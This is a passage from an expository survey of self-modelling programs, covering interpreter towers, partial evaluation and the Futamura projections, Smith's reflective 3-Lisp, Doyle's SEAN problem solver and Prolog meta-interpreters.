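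The program can also change the rules in its copy and see what happens. Amin and Rompf (2018) give an example with a similar evaluator in *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters*. They changed the line that looks up names so that it logs every use of a variable called n. When the altered evaluator runs an unmodified factorial program, it records n at each use.

The evaluator above cannot yet run its own text. It has no case for `cond` or `define`, and it needs its own `map`, because Racket's `map` cannot call the lists that the evaluator uses as closures. With those additions, one copy of the evaluator can run another. Each copy has its own `exp` and `env`. The inner copy cannot read the outer copy's variables, and the outer copy cannot read Racket's corresponding records. The inner copy can access the rule that creates pending work, but not the pending work itself. Editing the text it holds does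 not change the evaluator running it.

In Doyle's terms, this is static self-knowledge. A continuation would supply some of the dynamic kind, since it records exactly what remains to be done, but it belongs to the interpreter, and the interpreted program has no name for it. (3-Lisp later gave programs access to such records.)

### The cost of stacking

Adding 1 to 2 took seven calls of `my-eval` and two of `my-apply`. Each call involves several tests and list operations, so interpretation is slow. If an interpreter needs 20 steps for each step of the program it runs, a program that would take a second takes 20 seconds. If a second copy of the interpreter runs the first, each of the first copy's steps also takes 20 steps, and the time rises to 20 × 20 = 400 seconds. A third layer raises it to 20³ = 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours.

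The factor of 20 is only illustrative, but it is realistic. Amin and Rompf timed factorial computations in Pink, their small Lisp-like language, and found that interpreted programs ran 11 to 16 times slower than compiled ones. Stacks of interpreters also occur outside research on self-reference. Amin and Rompf give the example of a Python program running on a simulated processor, where the simulator is written in JavaScript and runs on a different kind of physical processor.

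This overhead matters for self-models because it multiplies with each level when a system reasons about its own reasoning by interpreting its interpreter.

### Partial evaluation and Futamura's projections

Many steps in the trace do not depend on the number 2. Whatever the input, `my-eval` determines that `(+ x 1)` is a list, that it does not begin with `quote`, and that `+` means addition. Partial evaluation takes a program and some of its inputs, carries out the steps that depend only on those inputs, and returns a program that performs the rest.

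The function power(x, n) returns 1 if n is 0 and otherwise returns x × power(x, n − 1). If n is known to be 3, a partial evaluator can settle every test in advance and return x × x × x × 1. If x is known to be 2 but n is unknown, it cannot tell whether n is 0, and an evaluator that kept expanding the inner call anyway would never stop. Amin and Rompf note that deciding which steps to take in advance and which to leave until the program runs is very hard in general. In many systems, the programmer therefore marks the steps.

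Write mix(p, s) for the program that results from specialising program p to a known first input s. By definition, for any second input d,

mix(p, s)(d) = p(s, d).

The function S in the proof of Kleene's theorem satisfies the same equation, but it leaves all the computation to the program it produces. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* therefore treats partial evaluation as an efficient way to implement S.

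In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura applied the idea to interpreters. An interpreter int has two inputs, a program called source and the data d for that program, and source is often known long before d. Three equations follow, now called the Futamura projections:

- mix(int, source) = target
- mix(mix, int) = compiler
- mix(mix, mix) = compiler generator

The first holds because target(d) = int(source, d), so target does what source does. It is source compiled into the language int is written in. In an example from *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (2016), specialising a machine-code C interpreter to a C program that computes powers produces a machine-code program that computes powers. Specialising `my-eval` to `(lambda (x) (+ x 1))` would similarly leave little more than the addition.

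Substituting mix for p and int for s gives the second equation. Then mix(mix, int)(source) = mix(int, source) = target, so mix(mix, int) is a compiler, since it turns source programs into compiled ones. By the same reasoning, mix(mix, mix)(int) = mix(mix, int), so the third program, mix(mix, mix), turns any interpreter into a compiler.

In the last two projections, mix works on its own text, which someone supplies as an input, whereas the program in Kleene's theorem obtains its text itself. Researchers in Copenhagen first ran all three projections on a computer in 1985. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* also states a theorem that partial evaluation can remove all the overhead of a natural self-interpreter.

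*Big-step and small-step Horn clause derivations applied to operational semantics* (2026) points out that the specialised program inherits the structure and complexity of the interpreter's computations, and can therefore be faster than the source program by more than a constant factor. For example, specialising an interpreter that stores the result of every call could turn a program that computes the same values repeatedly into one that computes each value once.

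### Collapsing a tower

Amin and Rompf found a way to remove a stack of interpreters in a single pass. An alternative is to turn every layer into a compiler and run the compilers one after another, but then each layer needs its own means of generating code.

Their evaluator for Pink sends every value it creates through a function called `maybe-lift`. The evaluator acts as an interpreter if `maybe-lift` returns the value unchanged. If it turns the value into a piece of code instead, later operations on the value produce more code, and the same evaluator acts as a compiler. In a stack, only the evaluator closest to the user's program compiles. The ones below it interpret as usual and pass its code-generating instructions down to the base language.

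Using this method, Amin and Rompf compiled a factorial program through several levels of self-interpretation. They got back the original program, apart from a standard rearrangement of its steps, and they claim the same result for any number of levels. In the example with three layers, the finished program would take about one second instead of 8,000. The slow layers still have to run once to produce the code, but not each time the program runs.

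Amin and Rompf supported the claim with experiments but did not prove it formally. Their languages are all close relatives of Lisp, and they left open how to collapse a stack that mixes unrelated kinds of language, such as one with a logic programming layer. Their method therefore does not yet cover the Python example.

Other researchers have applied the first projection to interpreters that do something besides run a program. *Retargeting an Abstract Interpreter for a New Language by Partial Evaluation* (2025) extends it to abstract interpreters, which establish facts about a program without running it on particular inputs, and uses it to adapt an abstract interpreter to a new language. *Compiling WebAssembly Concolic Execution with Staging, Continuations, and Snapshots (Extended Version)* (2026) concerns concolic execution, which explores a program's possible paths by running it, recording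 the conditions that led down one path, and solving for inputs that lead down another. An interpreter can do this for WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run, but slowly, so the paper presents a compiler to remove the overhead.

Compilation is a drawback when a system uses its evaluator as a self-model, because the compiled program no longer runs through the evaluator. Editing the line that looks up names, for example, has no effect until someone recompiles the program. Amin and Rompf addressed this in a second language, Purple, whose programs can change the rules of evaluation while they run and then recompile their functions under the new rules. In Purple, the factorial of 9 ran about 234 times faster compiled than interpreted, and still about 125 times faster with an evaluator modified to count steps of the computation.

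## Connecting a self-model to the running program

A program that holds an evaluator as text can look up the rules it runs by, but it cannot inspect or change its own execution. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, designed 3-Lisp to allow both. He got the idea in the summer of 1976 at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, while trying to learn KRL, a knowledge representation language, by describing KRL in KRL. He abandoned the exercise but kept the idea that a system might run on descriptions of itself. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982), presented the result. "Reflection" is his word for a system's ability to reason about its own processing and act on its conclusions.

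### Three requirements

Smith's 1984 conference paper *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* listed three things that a reflective system needs. The first is an account of itself, embedded in the system in a form it can use. This account must include some theory of the system, because a name alone is not enough to reason with. The second is a causal connection between the account and the system. The account must stay up to date as the system runs, and the system's behaviour must change to match any revisions it makes to the account. The third is a vantage point far enough from the activity to have it in view, but close enough to see the details that matter.

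Smith gives the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs a description of what she was doing when she capsized, because a general description of herself would be useless. Her conclusions must also affect how she paddles when she gets back in. And she has to do her thinking on the bank, since she would be too busy in the water and might have forgotten the details by the time she got home.

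Debuggers, which programmers use to find faults in running programs, already meet much of this standard. A debugger reads the machine's records of unfinished calls. These records are always accurate because the machine uses them to continue the run, and changing a record changes the run, so the causal connection works in both directions. But the records describe the program in terms of one implementation. The debugger also has a poor vantage point. Smith noted that programmers have to make it "tiptoe around its own stack frames" so that its variables don't collide with those of the program it inspects.

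A Lisp evaluator written in Lisp has the opposite strengths. Its account of Lisp is short and in Lisp's own terms, but has no connection to the process that runs the evaluator. Smith compared such an account to a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that the lecture applies to him. Running a whole program through the evaluator gives the same results as running it directly, apart from the time taken. The equivalence fails if the two are mixed partway through. An evaluator that receives an expression containing x in the middle of a direct run does not find x among its own variables. Likewise, an instruction to quit ends the program that the evaluator is running, but not the evaluator.

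### The tower and the reflective procedure

In 3-Lisp, the user's program is level 0. An interpreter at level 1, itself written in 3-Lisp, runs that program, an identical interpreter at level 2 runs the one at level 1, and so on without end. This stack is called the reflective tower. Every level uses the same language and the same interpreter text, but each has its own state because it is carrying out a different computation. Smith derived the tower from a non-reflective dialect, 2-Lisp, by imagining one interpreter between the machine and the program, then two, then three. 3-Lisp is the limit of that series, with the interpreter changed in one way to connect each level to the next.

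At each step the level-1 interpreter works with an expression, an environment (names and their values) and a continuation (what remains to be done with the result). In the three-line countdown program, when n has reached 2 and the interpreter is about to compute n − 1, the environment pairs n with 2, and the continuation is to store the result in n and go round the loop again.

At level 0 these facts are only implicit in the run, but at level 1 they are ordinary data that the interpreter's functions pass to one another. A program can therefore access its own state if some of its code runs at level 1. A reflective procedure is code that runs there. When a program calls one, the interpreter calls the procedure as if it were part of the interpreter and passes it the caller's unevaluated argument expressions, environment and continuation.

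This takes one extra test in an evaluator with continuations like the one Reynolds described:

```
(my-eval (first exp) env
  (lambda (f)
    (if (reflective? f)
        ((unwrap f) (rest exp) env k)
        (apply-as-usual f (rest exp) env k))))
```

Here `k` is the continuation of the whole expression. `unwrap` removes the label that marks `f` as reflective, so that level 1 can call it like any other function. The fourth line corresponds to the one that Smith called the essence of 3-Lisp. It is also the reason for the tower. The text of `f` comes from the user's program, but the level-1 interpreter calls it directly, so `f` runs at level 1 and the level-2 interpreter has to run it. `f` may in turn call a reflective procedure of its own, which will run at level 2 and receive the state of level 1. If programs may do this any number of times, no level can be the last one.

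### An escape, step by step

Smith's paper includes a working definition of an escape operator, which lets a program abandon a calculation partway and continue from an earlier point with a different answer. In a notation close to that of the evaluator, where `reflect` makes a reflective procedure and `bind` adds a name and its value to an environment, the definition is:

```
(define catch
  (reflect (args env k)
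    (my-eval (second args)
             (bind (first args)
                   (reflect (args2 env2 k2)
                     (my-eval (first args2) env2 k))
                   env)
             k)))
```

This program uses it:

```
(+ 2 (catch punt
       (* 3 (/ 4 (if (= x 1) (punt 15) (- x 1))))))
```

If x is 3, the program divides 4 by 2, multiplies by 3, adds 2 and gets 8. If x is 1, it would have to divide by zero, so it escapes with the value 15. The run with x equal to 1 goes as follows.

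1. The level-1 interpreter evaluates `+` and 2 and reaches the `catch` expression. The continuation at this point is to add 2 to whatever comes back, and finish.
2. `catch` is reflective, so the interpreter calls it at level 1. `args` contains the name `punt` and the unevaluated multiplication, `env` pairs x with 1, and `k` is the continuation from the first step.
3. `catch` adds `punt` to the environment and calls `my-eval` on the multiplication, with `k` as its continuation. This is the return to level 0. The user's program is running again, with one more name available to it.
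4. Evaluation works inwards until it reaches `(punt 15)`. The continuation has grown: divide 4 by the result, multiply by 3, add 2, finish.
5. `punt` is reflective too, so it receives that longer continuation as `k2`. It ignores `k2`, evaluates 15 and passes the result to `k`, which it still has from the second step.
6. `k` adds 2 and the answer is 17.

If `punt` had called `k2`, the program would have continued with the division and returned 2.8. If it had called no continuation, the program at level 0 would have stopped, which is how `quit`, another of Smith's examples, works.

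A user could not write this definition of `catch` in an ordinary Lisp, where the language has to supply the operator because a user's procedure has no access to `k`. In 3-Lisp, users can define even `if` and `quote`. The code that uses `catch` also needs no preparation. A programmer could get the same effect by passing continuations explicitly throughout the program, but she would have to decide to do this at the outset. A reflective procedure makes the continuation explicit only when the program needs it.

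Smith's `break` procedure uses the same mechanism for debugging. It stops the program, prints a message and opens a prompt where the user can examine the environment and continuation, then resume the program with a value she chooses. The procedure is a few lines long and, unlike a conventional debugger, does not depend on how a particular machine stores unfinished calls.

There is a price for giving procedures the text of their inputs. `(+ 1 2)` and `3` have the same value, but a reflective procedure can tell them apart, so replacing one with the other may change what a program does. (Mitchell Wand later proved that access of this kind leaves almost no two different expressions safely interchangeable.)

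### Running an infinite tower on a finite machine

Taken literally, the tower would never add 2 and 15. The interpreter at level 1 can add only by using addition, which the interpreter at level 2 must carry out, again by using addition, and so on. Smith described every such basic operation as travelling all the way to the top, with the answer coming back down like a bolt of lightning. A real machine must get the same results without passing each operation up through every level.

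It can do so for two reasons. The first is that at any moment a program has made only a finite number of reflective calls, so it has reached some highest level. Above that level, every interpreter is doing the same routine job on the same text, and a machine needs no record of it. The second is that, apart from some minor subroutines, whenever one of the interpreter's functions calls another, the call is the last thing the first function does, so there is nothing to come back to. All the unfinished work is in the continuation that the functions pass along. An interpreter that runs this interpreter therefore accumulates no unfinished work of its own.

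Jim des Rivières and Smith used both facts in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (1984). Their level-shifting processor is a single interpreter that works at one level at a time. It starts by running the user's program directly, as an ordinary interpreter would. When the program calls a reflective procedure, the processor shifts up by packing the program's environment and continuation into data and running the procedure's body as the interpreter at level 2 would have done. When that body calls one of the interpreter's standard functions, such as `my-eval`, the processor shifts down, because it can do the work of `my-eval` itself without interpreting its text. In the escape example, it shifts up at `catch`, down when `catch` calls `my-eval`, up again at `punt`, and finally down when `punt` evaluates 15. If it shifts up to a level the program has never visited, it creates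 that level's starting state, which is always the same. The whole processor takes about fifty lines of 2-Lisp.

Smith declined to say whether a 3-Lisp program has infinitely many interpreters above it or one that moves up and down, since the program's results would be the same either way. His thesis defines the environment and continuation that a reflective procedure receives as the ones that would have existed if the machine had been running the interpreter's text all along. The machine only has to produce the right data when a program requests it.

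Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand wanted to explain this behaviour without using a tower. In *Reification* (1984) they separated two operations. Reification turns the interpreter's current expression, environment and continuation into data that the program can read. Reflection, in their narrower use of the word, puts such data back as the interpreter's state. Two years later, in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, they described Brown, a small language with a full tower, and gave what they called a non-reflective account of it, in the ordinary mathematics used for languages without reflection.

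They use a metacontinuation. A continuation holds the unfinished work of one level, and the metacontinuation is a list of the continuations of all the levels above it. In the table, W1 stands for level 1 showing the result and waiting for more input after the program below it has finished. W2 stands for the same step at level 2, and so on.

| Moment in the escape example | Current continuation | Metacontinuation |
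|---|---|---|
| Before the call to `catch` | add 2, finish | W1, W2, W3, … |
| In the body of `catch` | W1 | W2, W3, W4, … |
| Back in the user's program | add 2, finish | W1, W2, W3, … |
| In the body of `punt` | W1 | W2, W3, W4, … |
| After `punt` has evaluated 15 | add 2, finish | W1, W2, W3, … |

Going up takes the first continuation off the list and makes it current, and passes the old one to the reflective procedure as data. Going down puts the current continuation back on the front of the list and installs the one that the procedure supplies. The list has no end, but a computer can store it as a few items and a rule for producing the next one, just as it can store "all the even numbers".

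Olivier Danvy and Karoline Malmkjær extended this in 1988 with the language Blond, whose metacontinuation keeps an environment as well as a continuation for each level. They also pointed out that when a program calls a continuation it has captured as data, the current continuation can either disappear or go onto the metacontinuation to resume later. They called captured continuations of the first kind jumpy and those of the second kind pushy.

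These accounts only partly meet a standard that Smith had set. In 1984 he had not yet worked out a mathematical semantics for 3-Lisp, and he warned that basing one on the implementation would be a failure. He wanted to define the language as the limit of taller and taller finite stacks, then prove that the implementation agrees with it. Wand and Friedman began from the metacontinuation, so their account explains the tower's behaviour without deriving it from a tower. Danvy and Malmkjær came closer, because they began with levels that interpret one another and used these to justify the metacontinuation. For someone who only wants to build a reflective system, the practical result is the same. The levels require no computation until a program uses them, and there is no fixed limit on how many it can use.

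### The theory determines what a program can see

A reflective procedure receives exactly what the interpreter passes around. In Smith's terms, an interpreter reifies a feature of the running program if it represents that feature as data, and absorbs it if it relies on having the same feature itself, as an evaluator does when it implements `if` with `if`. The sixteen-line Racket evaluator reifies the environment but absorbs the continuation, since it leaves Racket to keep track of what remains to be done. A tower of those evaluators would let a user write a procedure that tests whether a name has a value, but not `catch`, because her code would never receive the continuation `k`.

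3-Lisp reifies environments and continuations and absorbs almost everything else. All levels directly access the same store of lists and numerals, so no procedure receives a snapshot of the store as it was when the program called that procedure. 3-Lisp also does not represent the activity of running. A reflective procedure can obtain a continuation, which represents what remains to be done, but it cannot obtain whatever is doing it. Smith attributed this to the lack of a theory of what a process is that a designer could build into the language.

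Memory layout and elapsed time are missing for the same reason. An environment pairs a name with a value, not an address, and nothing in the interpreter refers to a clock. Smith thought this was right. He wanted 3-Lisp programs to reflect on 3-Lisp, whatever machine ran them. In his book *Computational Reflections* (MIT Press, 2026), he treats garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs, as a fact about how conventional machines implement Lisp, not about Lisp itself. He implemented 3-Lisp on a PDP-10, and he points out in his thesis that this did not make the PDP-10 reflective.

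The omission matters to a system that has to manage its own work. A 3-Lisp program that has been looping for three hours and has nearly filled the memory cannot get either fact from its environment and continuation. One remedy is a richer theory in which `my-eval` takes a fourth input, a count that rises by one at every call. Reflective procedures would receive the count too, so a program could stop after a million steps. But the count measures only steps of interpretation. Elapsed time is harder to fit into the tower, because an infinite stack of interpreters has no sensible running time. A program that could read a clock could detect that its basic operations finish much faster than they would if a tall tower were running, and infer that most of its tower was not running.

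Even a much richer theory of execution would leave out some knowledge about a program. Smith had 3-Lisp running within a few weeks in 1981, then spent the rest of the year working out how to explain its design. He concluded that the ideas that make a program coherent often appear nowhere in its code. His theory of what Lisp expressions stand for shaped all of 3-Lisp, but he had left it unstated, so a 3-Lisp program could not have found it by reading its own interpreter.

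### What a self-model is about

Smith cared most about that theory. He held that a self-model must be about the system as well as connected to it. A thermostat's dial affects the heating, but a description also stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. He thought the relation between expressions and what they stood for was too confused in existing Lisps to support a sound description of anything, let alone of the Lisps themselves.

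His evidence was a small detail of the Lisps of the time. Both `3` and `(quote 3)` evaluate to 3, although the first should stand for a number and the second for a numeral, the written mark for that number. As a result, `(+ 1 (quote 2))` returns 3, even though a number can't be added to a numeral. This doesn't affect most programs, but it matters when a program has to record a fact about its own notation, such as that the numeral 3 represents the number three. *Computational Reflections* points out that the natural way to write this is `(represents (quote 3) 3)`. Evaluation turns both inputs into 3, so the program records that 3 represents itself.

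2-Lisp and 3-Lisp therefore replace evaluation with two separate notions, designation and simplification. An expression designates the thing it stands for, which may be outside the machine. It simplifies to an expression that must be inside the machine and must designate the same thing. `(+ 1 2)` simplifies to the numeral 3, and both designate the number three. `'3`, with its quotation mark, designates the numeral and simplifies to itself. Adding 1 to `'2` is now a mistake, because `'2` does not designate a number. The same distinction applies between levels. Where the user's program works with the number 15, the level above works with the numeral, and 3-Lisp requires the programmer to mark the difference.

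Other researchers adopted the tower but not the semantics. Smith writes that later work almost entirely ignored the idea he thought most important, and that the facilities now called reflection in languages such as Java and Ruby have lost the element of meaning. He is equally critical of his own language, 3-Lisp. He says it was unusable because it was so strict about distinctions such as the one between a sequence of numerals and the description of a sequence of numbers, and that the people he designed it for couldn't understand it.

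In *Computational Reflections*, Brian Cantwell Smith revises his earlier view of the problem more than his view of the goal. In the early 1980s he thought that the confusion over numbers and numerals was easy to fix and that programmers would welcome the fix. He now sees it as a symptom of something wrong with computer science as a whole. He argues that the field uses words such as "semantics", "value" and "reference" for events inside the machine, and leaves the relation between programs and the world to programmers' unspoken understanding. His example is the philosopher John Haugeland, who once found himself registered as a student in a course he was also teaching. Suppose a university's computer identifies students by one set of numbers and staff by another. When asked whether the instructor was a student in the course, it compares the two identifiers, finds that they differ and answers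 no. The answer is false, but the computer has made no error by the official semantics of its programming language.

In a draft of the book, Smith also demands more of a reflective system than the three requirements of 1984. The system must represent both its ability to represent things and its ability to act, be able to act on both, and do all of this correctly. 3-Lisp could do this only within narrow limits, because its simplification rules covered numbers, truth values, sequences and its own internal structures. Smith planned a fourth dialect to deal explicitly with people, courses and other things outside the machine, but never completed it. In his thesis he examined, but did not endorse, the hypothesis that an intelligent machine works by manipulating representations independently of what they mean. He now considers the claim of independence too strong, and false of actual computers.

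Brown and Blond are evidence that much of reflection works without Smith's semantics. Escapes and debugging tools need only the causal connection, which also keeps the self-model accurate. The environment that a reflective procedure receives cannot be out of date, because the program will go on to use that same environment. This guarantee covers only the system's internal state. If a program describes one of its own procedures as finding the shortest route to Albuquerque, the description is about roads as well as code, and no connection between levels of a tower will correct it if it is wrong. Smith's distinctions matter for claims that involve the outside world, although 3-Lisp could not yet express such claims.

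Smith has long thought that self-description is the easier half of the problem. At a meeting of philosophers and cognitive scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the late 1970s, someone proposed that the real challenge for artificial intelligence was to build a computer aware of itself. Smith replied that he could easily build one if somebody first told him how to build a system aware of a tree.

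## Self-models that direct problem solving

3-Lisp lets a program read and change its own state, but the programmer still has to decide when that would be useful. In the 1978 MIT thesis proposal that distinguished static from dynamic self-knowledge, Jon Doyle had asked how a program with a great deal of knowledge should choose what to do next. He thought it would need a model of itself to choose well.

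### The problem of control

An advice taker of the kind McCarthy proposed has to accept new facts one at a time. Logic suits this, because adding a truth to a set of truths never makes any of the others false. Using the facts is harder, because a fact such as "resistances in series add up" doesn't specify when to draw conclusions from it. If ten facts apply at every step and the solution takes five steps, there are 100,000 sequences to try, most of which don't solve the problem. Doyle called this the problem of control.

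Some of the extra computation is needed even when there is only one thing to do. In an ordinary program, each instruction determines which instruction comes next. A program that accepts advice has to search its knowledge before every step, because someone may have added another possibility.

One remedy would be to give the program plain facts and an interpreter intelligent enough to use them well. Doyle thought this begged the question, since somebody would first have to build the intelligent interpreter. He preferred a simple interpreter and a richer language, in which people could also give advice about how to use the facts. Such advice is often about the solver's own activity, so the language needs words for the solver's states, actions and history. For example, a program can't follow the advice "Stop rephrasing the problem if it isn't helping" unless it can represent that it has been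 rephrasing the problem.

### The reflexive interpreter

A problem solver of this kind repeats three steps. It finds the actions that apply, chooses one, and executes it. Each step can be simple or elaborate. To find actions, the solver can look at the next instruction in a list, retrieve every method that matches the current goal, or treat the search for actions as a problem and apply all its abilities to it. To choose, it can pick at random, consult a list of preferences, or deliberate. The elaborate versions make each step slower but may save many steps.

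Doyle proposed writing this loop in the same language as the solver's knowledge, which makes the loop a meta-circular interpreter. The text of the loop gives the solver static self-knowledge, and the solver can have several such texts at different levels of detail. For dynamic self-knowledge, the solver records its goals and actions in a database that all its parts can read. It can then describe its activity in more general terms. For example, four entries that each record an attempt at the same goal become a single entry recording that the solver is repeating itself, and a rule can respond to that entry.

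One of Doyle's example rules applies when a choice has more than five candidates. The solver should then "try to reorganize the data base" so that its relevance tests rule out more of them. Suppose the first step of the loop finds seven methods for a goal. The solver records that it faces a choice among seven, and the rule matches that record, so reorganising the database becomes an action it can take before committing to a method. The rule does not mention what the methods are for, so it would apply equally to chess and to circuit design. A reflective procedure in 3-Lisp could not use the rule as it stands, because it receives an environment and a continuation, and neither contains a list of options. Someone would have to add options to the theory that the interpreter embodies.

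Doyle took much of this from NASL, Drew McDermott's program for designing electronic circuits. When NASL was stuck, it could try to restate its problem, and it had a rule against trying to restate the task of restating. NASL worked, but it had only fragments of a self-model and a sketchy record of its own history.

### Compiling plans

A solver that consulted its self-model before every action would make little progress. Doyle conceded that it was "impossibly inefficient" to keep checking for all relevant information and to record every intermediate result. He proposed letting the solver compile its plans. A plan, in his sense, is an incomplete program with many annotations, structured as a network of goals with notes on how they depend on one another. The solver analyzes a plan together with the model of its own interpreter, identifies the checks that can't make a difference, and produces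 a faster procedure that omits them.

For example, one procedure may search the database for any method that can sort a list. If the solver can establish that the database contains only one, it can insert that method directly and skip the search. It can also put unordered steps into a fixed order, or build in a choice that usually turns out the same way.

Doyle illustrated the reasoning with the Lisp evaluator itself. He started from the following, written in the notation used for the Racket evaluator. An atom is an expression that is not a list, such as a name, and `eval-all` evaluates each item of a list.

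```
(define (eval x env)
  (cond ((atom? x) (lookup x env))
        ((atom? (first x))
         (apply (eval (first x) env) (eval-all (rest x) env)))
        ((eq? (first (first x)) 'lambda)
         (apply (first x) (eval-all (rest x) env)))
        (else
         (apply (eval (first x) env) (eval-all (rest x) env)))))
```

The second case applies only if `(first x)` is an atom. It then calls `eval` on `(first x)`, and `eval` begins by testing whether its input is an atom. This test always succeeds here, so the solver can replace the call with what `eval` would do next, `(lookup (first x) env)`.

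The last case applies only if `(first x)` is not an atom, so there the same test is bound to fail. The solver can't simply delete the test from `eval`, because other calls need it. It can split the function in two instead:

```
(define (eval x env)
  (if (atom? x) (lookup x env) (eval-list x env)))

(define (eval-list x env)
  (cond ((atom? (first x))
         (apply (lookup (first x) env) (eval-all (rest x) env)))
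        ((eq? (first (first x)) 'lambda)
         (apply (first x) (eval-all (rest x) env)))
        (else
         (apply (eval-list (first x) env) (eval-all (rest x) env)))))
```

Excluding tests on the inputs 1 and 2, the first version tests for atoms five times to find the function in `((g 1) 2)`: once on the whole expression, twice on `(g 1)` and twice on `g`. The second version needs three tests. Doyle worked the example by hand to show the information a compiler would need. Each change between the versions depends on a fact about the program's own text, namely which tests have already succeeded or failed when control reaches a given line.

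This is close to partial evaluation. Doyle also planned a compiler that would symbolically execute a meta-circular interpreter on a program, and he planned to apply the compiler to itself. He believed nobody had investigated this technique, although Futamura had described it seven years earlier.

An advice taker that compiles its plans can miss later advice. If someone adds a second sorting method after the solver has built in the first, the compiled procedure will ignore it. Doyle expected such errors and wanted the solver to treat each one as a sign that an assumption behind the procedure had failed. The solver should then go back to the slower, more general plan, and compile it again if errors became frequent.

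### What Doyle built

Doyle (1980), in *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, turned the proposal into a design for a program called SEAN. The design treats reasoning as a kind of action, so SEAN can deliberate about which conclusion to draw the same way it deliberates about which block to move. SEAN keeps explicit records of its beliefs, desires, intentions and skills, and of its reasons for them.

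Reasons can defeat other reasons. Suppose SEAN has to choose between a simple way of writing a program and a complicated one. One reason for choosing the simple way is that the result will be easier to maintain. A second reason, that the simple way runs slowly, defeats the first. A third, that hardly anyone will use the program, defeats the second, so the first counts again. Since all three remain on record, SEAN can explain its choice and reconsider if the program turns out to be popular. Doyle preferred this to giving each option a numerical score, because a score doesn't record why one option beat another.

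TORPID, the careful version of SEAN's interpreter, is a plan in SEAN's own language. It forms intentions from desires, collects the intentions that SEAN can work on now, chooses one, finds methods for it, chooses a method, carries it out, and continues. Each choice is also an intention, so SEAN can deliberate about it with all the means it has for other decisions.

Something has to run this plan, and it can't always be another copy of the plan. Doyle used a short Lisp procedure that goes through roughly the same steps with default choices built in, and works only on the steps of TORPID. SEAN therefore needs only two levels, while 3-Lisp has an endless tower of them. The drawback is that the lower level applies the defaults without examining them.

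When Doyle submitted the thesis, no complete version of SEAN worked. He had tested several simpler versions of the interpreter on small problems, and other people had used an earlier form of the component that keeps track of reasons. He guessed that the records might take up 100 times as much space as a conventional program's. His test programs could spend 15 minutes of processor time on trivial problems and then run out of memory, and he thought a proper test would need machines a thousand times larger. One of his computers, the KA-10, gave a program a little over a megabyte. A thousand times that is about a gigabyte, which is less than an ordinary phone has now.

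Doyle defended the overhead with an argument about growth. A blind search with two options at each step needs about 2ⁿ attempts for a problem of n steps. Suppose a program with full records can go straight to the solution but does 100 times as much work at each step, or 100n units in total. At ten steps, the two do about the same amount of work (1,024 attempts and 1,000 units). At twenty steps, the search needs over a million attempts and the other program needs 2,000 units of work. This argument assumes that self-knowledge removes the need to search. Doyle expected the work to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, but he could not run SEAN on problems large enough to find out.

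SEAN also lacked a sizeable body of knowledge about any subject except itself. Smith had this situation in mind when he asked for a system aware of a tree. Doyle left several other tasks to future work, including a library of plans, a vocabulary of advice, and guidelines for when to compile.

The thesis describes how SEAN could be wrong about itself. In one example, SEAN records that it moved a block, but the compiled procedure it used had first moved a second block out of the way without recording it. Asked whether it moved the second block, SEAN finds no such action in its history. If its static self-knowledge includes the fact that other procedures can call the block-moving routine, it can at least reply that it might have moved the block without being aware of it. So the compilation that makes such a solver fast enough to use also creates gaps in its dynamic self-knowledge, which it has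 to fill by inference from its static self-knowledge.

### Theories about proofs and rules about rules

Other researchers in the 1970s gave programs smaller self-models that were easier to finish. FOL, which Richard Weyhrauch developed at Stanford, is a proof checker for first-order logic. It represents a theory and a separate metatheory about that theory's sentences and proofs. Two reflection principles connect them. If the theory proves a sentence A, the metatheory may assert that A is provable. If the metatheory proves that A is provable, the theory may assert A.

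The second principle can save a great deal of work. Suppose the theory is arithmetic and someone wants to prove that two sums of fifty terms are equal because they contain the same terms in a different order. In the theory, this takes one step for each exchange of neighbouring terms. In the metatheory, she can prove once that any two sums with the same terms are provably equal. She then only has to check that the two lists of terms match, and the second principle lets her assert the equality in arithmetic. The metatheory must be right, because a false claim about what is provable would introduce an unproved sentence into arithmetic.

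Weyhrauch's program, FOL, could also explain each action it took in checking a proof. Doyle based SEAN's language for concepts on FOL. He reported in 1980 that FOL had been running for some time and that people had applied it to several projects, but he could not say the same of SEAN. FOL had less to control, though, because it checked proofs instead of searching for solutions, so it had few kinds of action to describe.

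Randall Davis, also at Stanford, worked on the second step of Doyle's loop, the choice. In his 1976 thesis he added meta-rules to systems that draw conclusions from many if-then rules. The best-known examples come from MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. Under one of them, if the patient has a pelvic abscess, the program should try rules that mention one family of bacteria before rules that mention another. When MYCIN has a goal, it first collects the rules that bear on it. The meta-rules then reorder or shorten that list before the program tries the rules on it. A meta-rule picks out rules by what they mention, so it also covers rules added later.

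The self-model here is the program's own rules, treated as data. It doesn't record what the program has done, so a meta-rule of this type can't detect that the program is repeating the same steps. There is also little evidence that meta-rules save effort. MYCIN was a good system for demonstrating the mechanism, but it had only a few hundred rules and could easily try every relevant one, so it was a poor test of how much effort meta-rules save.

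Doyle objected to both systems because they sort statements into levels, with each level describing the one below. He thought that knowledge at one level would be hard to use at another, or would need time-consuming translation. Because useful advice often mentions the state of the solver and the state of the problem together, he wanted a single language for everything. The pelvic abscess rule mentions both the patient and the program's rules, which suggests that knowledge was easier to combine across levels than he feared. Separate levels also block the kind of paradox that Richard Montague derived in 1963 for theories that discuss their own sentences too freely, an advantage that Doyle set aside.

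### Interpreters for logic programs

The most widely used technique of this kind comes from Prolog, a language whose programs are lists of facts and rules. This program describes three places on a one-way circuit:

```
edge(a, b).   edge(b, c).   edge(c, a).
path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Z), path(Z, Y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". There is a path from X to Y if there is an edge from X to Y, or if there is an edge from X to some Z and a path from Z to Y. The query for all nodes reachable from a returns b, c, a, b, c, a, and so on forever.

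Prolog programmers can change how such a program runs without changing the program. They write a meta-interpreter, which treats the rules as data. The simplest one has two lines:

```
solve([]).
solve([Goal | Others]) :- rule(Goal, Body), solve(Body), solve(Others).
```

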